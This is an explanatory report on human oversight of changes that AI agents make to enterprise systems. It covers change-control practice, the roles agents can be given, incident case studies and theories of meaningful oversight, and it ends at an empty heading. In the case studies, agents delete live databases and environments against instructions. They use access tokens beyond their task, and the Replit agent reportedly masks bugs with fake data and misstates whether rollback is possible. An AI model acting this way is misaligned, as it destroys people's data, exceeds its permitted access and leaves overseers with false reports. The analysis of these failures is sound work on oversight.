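# Human oversight requirements for AI-assisted changes to enterprise systems

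## How do companies change their systems, and where do AI agents come in?

Human oversight of AI-assisted changes to enterprise systems means that people review the changes AI agents propose or make to a company's IT, and stop, amend or undo them where necessary. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or edit configuration. Some agents only recommend actions to engineers, while others change systems while customers are using them. The requirements for oversight come partly from the European Union's AI Act, which covers only some of these agents, and partly from change-control procedures and industry rules that are much older than AI agents.

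Those procedures exist because changes can break things. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, examined more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, about 35,000 per firm. It reported in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) that 1.6% of changes led to an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption or loss of quality in a service. Changes caused more than 13,700 incidents that year, and customers could notice 14% of them.

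### From request to live system

An operational change is a change to a system in live use, such as its code, configuration, data, access rights or infrastructure. The usual path for one has altered little in decades. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011), from the US standards institute, breaks it into nine steps:

1. Someone requests the change.
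2. Staff enter the request in a change record, often called a ticket.
3. They determine whether this kind of change needs individual approval at all.
4. Someone who knows the system analyses what the change would do to its security.
5. Engineers test it.
6. A person or board with authority approves it.
7. Authorised staff deploy it, which means putting it into the live system.
8. They check that it went in correctly.
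9. They close the record.

The eighth step is easy to skip, but NIST insists on this check because a harmless change can still do damage if someone installs it badly. If the check fails, engineers may use rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. Rollback works only if the company saved that earlier state.

Software teams do much of this through the pull request, a proposed set of code edits that colleagues read and discuss before anyone merges it into the main copy. Automated tests run on the proposal, and after the merge a deployment tool may install the new code on the live system.

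Separation of duties means that whoever makes a change may not approve it. NIST calls for at least one authorised person, independent of the requester, to vet each change that falls under the procedure. It also points out that without limits on access, nothing prevents someone from making changes outside the process. An agent with an administrator's access rights can likewise bypass an approval requirement that is written down but not enforced by access limits.

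### Routine, normal and emergency changes

Most companies do not put every change through the full process. A standard change is common and low-risk, follows a set procedure, and is approved in advance. Atlassian, which makes software for IT departments, gives the examples of adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical one. Under NIST's guide, engineers still test and document these changes, but they do not need separate approval for each one.

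A normal change goes through the complete process, but some changes need more scrutiny than others. Moving to a new data centre may need a formal risk assessment, while a small improvement may need only a colleague's review.

An emergency change must go in as soon as possible, for instance to end an outage or close a security hole, so the firm shortens the reviews and completes them afterwards. In the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up 3 to 5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident. The FCA warns that this figure may understate the risk, because an incident was often already open for the fault that the engineers were fixing.

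Many firms convene a change advisory board to assess, prioritise, authorise and schedule riskier changes. NIST calls its equivalent a configuration control board and accepts as few as two members for a small, low-impact system. Larger boards include people from operations, security and the business.

The evidence that these boards catch bad changes is weak. In the FCA's sample, they approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected nothing all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate. A higher failure rate is expected because major changes are harder, and the high approval rate might mean that teams repair weak proposals before the board meets. In the FCA's view, many boards perform "flight control", coordinating changes more than judging them.

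*Streamlining change approval*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA (unrelated to the EU regulation with the same initials), reports no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team was associated with fewer failed changes. It was associated with slower delivery, which encourages teams to save up their work into large, risky releases. DORA recommends review by a colleague close to the work, backed by automated tests. This still separates duties, and it leaves the change advisory board to coordinate teams and settle business trade-offs.

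### Infrastructure kept as code

Many companies now describe their servers, networks and databases in text files and let a tool make the real systems match. This practice, called infrastructure as code, matters for oversight because the tool can show a change before making it.

Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, works in two stages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan stage reads the current state of the systems, compares it with the configuration files, and lists the actions that would make the systems match the files. Nothing changes until someone runs the apply stage, so a reviewer can see that a server is due to be destroyed before it happens.

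The list can become outdated if a colleague changes the system after the review, because a new plan made from the same files may then have different effects. Terraform lets the team save the plan and apply that exact file, which HashiCorp says guarantees that the applied changes match the approved ones. The reviewer still has to understand what the listed actions mean for the business.

### Architecture decisions

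An architecture decision is a choice about how systems are structured and connected, which many later changes depend on. Choosing whether to keep all customer data in one database or split it by country is an architecture decision, while giving a database more memory is an operational change. An engineer can often tell within minutes whether the extra memory helped. Problems with the split may not appear for years, and by then dozens of other systems rely on it.

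An operational fix can also amount to an architecture decision. Suppose an agent speeds up a slow service by setting up a second copy of the data, and other teams start to read from the copy. The firm now depends on that copy, though nobody decided that it should. Under NIST's procedure, organisations guard against this by checking that changes are consistent with their overall architecture.

Agents mostly advise on architecture, and people make the decisions. According to a forecast published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), this will continue, with agents handling routine provisioning and recovery on pre-approved paths while humans still review architecture. The forecast is based on conversations with engineering teams and on industry trends, so it shows what practitioners expect more than what works.

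### What agents do in late 2026

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is a good example of an operations agent. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live systems running.) The agent investigates faults in systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and can run any action available in Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. Microsoft lists several kinds of database among the services the agent handles.

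Unlike a script, which runs the same action every time, an AI agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and giving it more capacity in another. This flexibility is the main appeal of agents, but it makes their work hard to treat as a standard change, where a company approves a fixed procedure once and then trusts it. With an agent, the company has to approve a range of possible actions.

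Agents also write much of the code. AI-authored code made up more than half of all merged code in the second quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026). *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites a study in which organisations using a particular coding agent merged 26% more changes than organisations without it. Agents increase output because each can take on a whole task from one instruction, and an engineer can run several at once.

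People move from writing code to reviewing it. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) describes this shift and reports higher volume and lower quality at every later stage of the work. DX and Faros both sell measurement tools to engineering managers, so their figures deserve some caution, but Google Cloud (2025) also found that AI adoption was associated with less stable software delivery. It attributed the instability to rising volume where testing and other controls were weak.

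Individual changes by agents do not appear to be larger than those by humans, although an agent can edit files across a codebase in one go and DX reports concern about the size of pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 pull requests by agents with 6,135 by humans and found that the agents' were smaller. The humans' were merged more often, 82.8% of the time against 76.8%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents touched slightly fewer files, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. The total amount of change that reaches reviewers in a week certainly grows, even if each change is modest.

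### An agent at a payments firm

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A payments firm has an agent that looks after its live customer database. The agent detects that staff wait several seconds whenever they search for a customer by phone number. In one request, it proposes adding an index on the phone number and dropping a column that holds an old customer reference. No query in the last 90 days of logs has used that column.

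An index is a sorted lookup structure that the database keeps beside the table, like the index of a book. Building one on a busy system can temporarily slow other work, but it does not change the customer data, and an engineer can delete the index with one command.

Dropping the column deletes a value for every customer. An engineer can easily recreate the empty column, but can restore the values only from a usable backup or another copy. The agent inferred that nothing uses the column from 90 days of logs, which could miss a program that reads it once a year, such as for a tax report. The same request also includes a sensible, reversible improvement.

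### Four roles for the agent

How much the firm has at stake depends on the role it has given the agent.

| Role | At the payments firm | When people exercise control |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The agent reports the slow search and suggests both changes. An engineer writes and runs any commands. | Before action, since nothing happens unless a person does it |
| Drafts a change | The agent writes the commands and opens a change record. Engineers review and run them. | Before action, through the ordinary review |
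| Acts after approval | The agent submits the commands and waits. Once a reviewer accepts, software runs them. | Before action, at an approval step |
| Acts alone and reports | The agent runs both commands and notifies the team. | During action if someone is watching, otherwise afterwards |

A proposed change cannot proceed past an approval step until someone with authority accepts it. The reviewer examines the change and may accept, amend or reject it. Either the agent itself or an executor, a separate program with its own limited access rights, then carries out the change.

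Vendors make similar distinctions. *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts agents into four "scopes" and gives a practical test for the most important boundary. An agent that can alter anything without a human approving that specific action belongs in the third scope or higher, with the agents that act on their own. By this test, an engineer who tells the payments agent to "fix the slow search" and walks away has not approved the loss of the column.

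The same product can play different roles depending on its settings. Microsoft's agent has a read-only mode, a Review mode in which it proposes actions and an administrator approves or denies them, and an Autonomous mode in which it acts and then reports. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for incidents on production systems (those in live use), but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. Even in Review mode, the agent asks for approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It can send an email, for example, without asking.

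### Before, during and after

The table's last column lists three modes of oversight: approval before action, supervision during action and review afterwards. Researchers often call the person who approves each decision "in the loop" and the person who monitors and can intervene "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It also gives the weakness of each position. Approval is the strongest control but the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping under a heavy load. Monitoring becomes less reliable as the person's vigilance fades. Reviewing overall results scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

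The payments firm's two changes show how much the choice of oversight depends on the action. Building an index on a large table can take long enough for an engineer who sees trouble to cancel it. Dropping a column may finish before anyone has read the alert, so supervision during the action does almost no good, and a review the next morning comes after the data is gone. A person has a real chance to stop the drop only if it needs approval beforehand.

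Some scholars would not call that approval oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, which treats a person as a component of a process if the process cannot produce a result without them. Oversight, in their sense, comes from someone outside the normal chain who can correct it. Companies use the word more loosely, but the distinction matters in practice because a required reviewer can also fail, so someone should check the reviewer's work too.

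A company can let an AI agent read logs and run tests freely, and require approval only for commands that alter a live system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that nobody can approve each action of an agent working through a long task, but that is too strong for operational changes, where a person can review just those commands.

People can also exercise control before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's work into specification, action and inspection, and argues that effective supervision shifts from the action phase to the other two. Dhanorkar and colleagues found something similar in interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers watched agents and reviewed the results, but they also set limits in advance and planned with the agent. At the payments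 firm, such a limit could be as simple as a database account that lets the agent create indexes but not drop columns.

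## What has gone wrong when AI agents changed live systems?

In several well-known failures, people relied on instructions alone to restrain an agent, or gave it far more access than its task needed. Enough detail is public to reconstruct four cases between July 2025 and April 2026. Most of the accounts come from people with a stake in who gets the blame, and Amazon disputes much of what newspapers reported about two of the cases.

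### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an online tool in which an AI agent builds and runs an application from a conversation with the user. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent about nine days using the tool to build an app for SaaStr. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July, before the deletion, that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

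He then reported that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

None of this limited what the agent could do. The preview and live versions of the app shared a database, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent had direct access to live records during development sessions. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

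The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", and many news stories repeated the word. But an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and should not be treated like a log. This agent got even an easily checked fact wrong when it told Lemkin that rollback would not work; he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). The deletion had removed records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and those records might have stayed lost if he had believed the agent.

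Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so it would describe the recovery options correctly.

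The separate databases matter most because they protect live data whether or not the agent follows instructions. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, while the published app normally uses a different one. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### Amazon's Kiro tool, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS sells and also uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* summarises the newspaper's findings.

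The sources also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. They said the engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although this is normally required.

Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 AWS regions. It said no customer had contacted the company about the outage. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights that a person or program can use) that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

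Much of this is compatible with the newspaper's report. Both accounts describe someone with too much access, and anyone with those rights could have caused the same outage. But the access rights explain only how a live environment could be deleted, not why a person or an agent chose to delete it to fix a problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. An agent with excessive rights might immediately try a drastic repair that an engineer with the same rights might not consider for years.

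Kiro asks for approval by default, so either the engineer agreed to the deletion or someone had allowed the agent to act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter. Even with the default in place, the request would go to the engineer already using the tool, which provides a useful pause but not separation of duties.

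Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access and trained staff. This remedy makes sense whichever account of the cause is correct. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

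### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

The next dispute concerned Amazon's retail site, which had four severe incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. During the longest, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting.

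The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for that meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting.

Amazon gave a different account. It said the outages were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error, not an AI failure, and said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. It said it had since updated its internal guidance.

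According to this account, the AI tool only gave advice, so it could contribute to the incident without access to the live system. The engineer had that access and was also the first human check on the advice. Amazon gave no details of the advice and did not say whether a second person had reviewed the change. A second reviewer might also have accepted the advice, because advice from an outdated page can look sensible to someone who does not know the page is outdated.

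NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, Amazon's site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's Q tool was reportedly one of the triggers. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the 5 March outage, which happened after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

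If these figures are right and only one incident involved AI, the wiki incident was presumably the one on 2 March. In that case, the far larger loss came from a change that did not involve AI and bypassed an existing approval process.

#### The reported sign-off rule

Treadwell reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as a rule already in force. It said that Amazon had always had ordinary code review, but that a requirement specifically for AI output was new.

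Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It has also said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

Business Insider described a broader 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated checks. Treadwell called such measures "controlled friction". As described, they apply to code from any source, so they are consistent with Amazon's claim that it has no special rule for AI. The senior sign-off rule is best treated as a reported plan that the company denies having adopted.

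A rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers declaring that they used AI, and it is unclear whether typing in a command after reading an AI tool's advice would count as AI-assisted. By Amazon's account, such a rule would not have applied to the 5 March change. A rule for the most important systems would apply whether or not engineers used AI.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 it lost its live database to an agent that was supposed to be working on a test system. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, set out the events in a long post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

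1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login details did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
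4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete volumes.
5. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's programming interface (API) carried it out immediately without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the live database, and the backups stored with it appeared to be gone too. The deletion took nine seconds.

The main safeguard on PocketOS's side was written instructions. Under Cursor's built-in rules and the company's own project settings, the agent was not supposed to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and nobody had asked. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible but calls for the same caution as the Replit agent's. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems that receive an agent's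 commands have to enforce the limits.

PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote the post while he still believed much of the data might be lost for good. Railway later recovered it, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirm this. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, but the permanent damage was much smaller than the post suggests.

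Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepts most of the story but disputes two points. One is Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Railway says that users could create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that its setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. As Railway describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a program can act more than what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have stopped this deletion, but one confined to the live environment might not have.

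Crane also wrote that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data. Railway says that it stores separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen.

Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it gave no such window to those using its API, even though programs, including agents, can delete things much faster. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee explained it to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, and quoted documentation that described deletion through the API as permanent.

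Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to the API, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make the choice of token clearer. The window allows rollback only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane also wanted destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

### Reports since then

Similar reports have continued with newer models. In July 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab described a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had given the agent unrestricted rights and that backups saved only part of the data.

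In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributes the loss to an agent working unsupervised with access to the production server. These cases are less well documented than the PocketOS one, but the reported causes are familiar.

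### What kind of failure was each one?

The four cases contain five separate failures, because the two retail outages with published figures had different causes.

| Incident | What went wrong with the human check | Did the agent have excess access? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | It bound the agent only by instruction | Yes, to the live database |
| Kiro | No second person had to approve, according to the Financial Times's sources | Yes, through the engineer's role, which Amazon says was misconfigured |
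| Amazon retail, outdated wiki | An engineer accepted wrong advice | No sign of it, since the tool only advised |
| Amazon retail, 5 March | Someone reportedly deployed the change without the required approval | No agent involved, on Amazon's account |
| PocketOS | It bound the agent only by instruction | Yes, through a token from an unrelated file |

Mistakes at Replit and PocketOS led to losses because the AI agents had more access than they needed. If the PocketOS agent had not found a usable token, the deletion would have failed even if the agent ignored its instructions. Amazon's 5 March outage shows a similar weakness in a process meant for people. The company had an approval procedure, but its systems apparently let someone deploy without following it.

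Only the wiki incident involved a person who looked at an AI tool's suggestion and wrongly accepted it, but such errors are not necessarily rare. When a reviewer approves a bad change, it looks like any other failed change, with a human name on the record, and rarely makes the news. A deleted database gets much more attention, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days. News reports are therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers fail, so researchers have to measure that directly.

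Reported incidents also don't give a failure rate for agents. The FCA could calculate a failure rate for changes at the firms it sampled because it counted the successful changes too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Readers can't tell whether that is a lot or very few without knowing how many changes agents made over the same period. Amazon said after the Kiro outage that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but only Amazon has the change records needed to test that claim.

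## What makes human oversight of a change meaningful?

Suppose an engineer at the payments firm opens the agent's request, reads that it will add an index and drop an unused column, and clicks "accept". The change record will show that a person approved the change, but not whether that person had time to examine it or any way to find out whether a yearly tax report still needs the column. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have tried to work out what conditions an approval like this must meet to count as oversight. Most of them had weapons, courts or welfare offices in mind, so their answers need some testing against cases like an engineer approving a database change.

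### Four conditions for a reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions, each of which can be turned into a question about the reviewer.

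| Condition | What it means | Question about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the outcome | Can they stop the change? |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation they are deciding on | Can they know what it will do? |
| Self-control | The person can choose any available course of action and carry it through | Are they able to attend? |
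| Fitting intentions | The person wants what the role requires, here to reduce risk | Do they want to find faults? |

A stop button that does not work gives the overseer no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option". A reject button is also a pseudo-option if the agent can still drop the column through its own database account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change still goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the change. An option can be unattractive and still be real. If the engineer can only accept or reject the whole request, rejecting it means another day of slow searches but saves the column.

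Epistemic access requires the reviewer to know, though not perfectly, what the agent is about to do, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would follow. A database engineer immediately understands a command to drop a column, but may have to ask the finance team whether the business still needs the values. The agent's statement that nothing uses the column can make this harder to judge because of anchoring, in which people more readily notice evidence that fits a conclusion they have already seen. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could form their own judgment before seeing the system's output.

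Self-control depends on working conditions as well as willpower. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, oversight of the fleet is ineffective, however conscientious the person is. An engineer on the fortieth request of a night shift may lack self-control too, and only whoever planned the shift can fix that. People can still exercise self-control when they react quickly. Someone who cancels an index build the moment payments slow down has made a real decision, even if it was nearly a reflex.

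A reviewer with fitting intentions tries to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests, so someone who rejects everything to be safe does not qualify. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, such as a hiring manager who has to pick the strongest candidates and also check that the tool ranking them is fair. An engineer whose manager counts closed tickets has a similar conflict. Reviewers who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may also let doubtful outputs through to avoid the paperwork.

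Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally, though not necessarily legally, responsible for an outcome. An effective reviewer is therefore morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This also means that a company cannot make an engineer morally responsible just by entering their name in the approver field.

The account is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts. Two managers could therefore apply it to the same reviewer and disagree. Because it is a conceptual analysis, it identifies what reviewers need but does not establish how many have it.

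### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. People now use it in many other contexts (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They assess the whole arrangement of people, software and rules, whereas Sterz and colleagues assess one person. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

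A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

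The payments agent has the same flaw. Its 90 days of logs could look the same whether or not a yearly tax report reads the column, so it could make the same proposal in both cases. The agent tracks recent use, but the firm cares whether anyone needs the data. A reviewer can correct this only if they would have rejected the request had the tax report existed.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. If no single person understands both, there can be a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate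 what the weapon can do.

Suppose an IT department uses an AI agent to make changes to its payments system. The team that installed the agent knows that it sees only 90 days of logs, but assumes that reviewers are responsible for individual changes. The reviewer accepts that responsibility but believes the agent has checked everything. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for the change. No one here does both, and a database column is deleted.

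People can have meaningful control over a system without approving each of its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control can also come from earlier choices and from the system's surroundings, although some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control on a road with separate cycle lanes. Similarly, limits on the agent's database account give the firm some control even when no one is awake to supervise it.

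On their account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong if it serves somebody's bad goals. A company also has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and tracking and tracing don't determine whose should prevail when they conflict. For example, the support team wants faster searches, the finance team wants its records, and a privacy officer may be glad to see an old identifier go.

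### The data protection test

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". An employer could try to avoid the restriction by having someone click through the computer's decisions, so regulators had to say how much human involvement is enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses European guidance on this point, which requires more than "a token gesture" and says the person must have the authority and competence to override the outcome.

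The UK replaced its own Article 22 with more permissive rules on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. These still depend on whether there was meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains the idea in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on which the ICO (2026) consulted until 29 May. Under the draft, the person involved should:

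- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

This review has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In the ICO's example, a manager who reviews clock-in data before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. The ICO's list overlaps heavily with causal power and epistemic access. It does not mention tiredness or conflicting incentives, but the ICO does not present it as complete.

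The test applies only to decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit or freezing a bank account. Adding an index involves no such decision, and neither does dropping the column, because the agent changes every customer's record without evaluating any customer. Most changes to enterprise systems therefore fall outside the test, and companies can apply it to them only by analogy.

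The analogy works well for authority, competence and timing, but less well for the rule that a person must consider every case. A server has no claim to have its own case considered, as someone refused a loan does, so a company can reasonably approve a class of harmless changes once instead of reviewing each one.

A change can also affect later decisions about people. For example, the agent might propose a lower threshold for freezing accounts on suspicion of fraud, and an engineer might approve it. In the ICO's view, designing or building an automated system does not count as involvement in the decisions it later makes. By that reasoning, careful review of the new threshold would not make the resulting freezes human decisions, and the firm would still need to apply the test to the freezes.

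### Green's objection

Green doubts that such tests can do what lawmakers want. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He compared the policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

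None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines it precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily. Green argues that all three fall short in practice. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, explanations can increase trust in bad advice, and training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. The underlying problem is that organisations adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff at some task, then make the same staff check its output.

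Green also draws a political conclusion from this, that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is pointless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and if it does change them, it has to be trustworthy. A company makes the same mistake if it considers an agent too unreliable to drop database columns alone, adds a reviewer, and never checks whether the reviewer catches bad requests.

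Green's evidence comes largely from predictions about people. A judge cannot check at the hearing whether a defendant will offend again, whereas an engineer can try a change on a copy of the database or search the company's code for the column's name. His objection is therefore weaker for changes that engineers can test, but it applies fully to effects that no test will reveal, such as those on a yearly report run by another department. The research he cites also includes a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

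### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer who cannot prevent failures may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. Green cites work by Elish (2019) on a long-standing pattern in which human operators take the blame when technical systems break down, even though more powerful people shaped those systems. Oversight rules can strengthen this pattern by ensuring that an operator is always present.

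Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

Amazon attributed both the Kiro outage and the outdated wiki page to user error. These explanations fit the same pattern, but they could still be true. A fairer way to judge such cases is to apply the conditions from Sterz and colleagues and check whether the engineer had the power to prevent the outage, the knowledge to see it coming and the capacity to act. If any of these was missing, whoever arranged the work bears at least part of the responsibility.

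People seem to sense when they are powerless. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. However, the experiment measured participants' own sense of responsibility, and an employer assigning blame may judge them differently.

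### Two replies to Green

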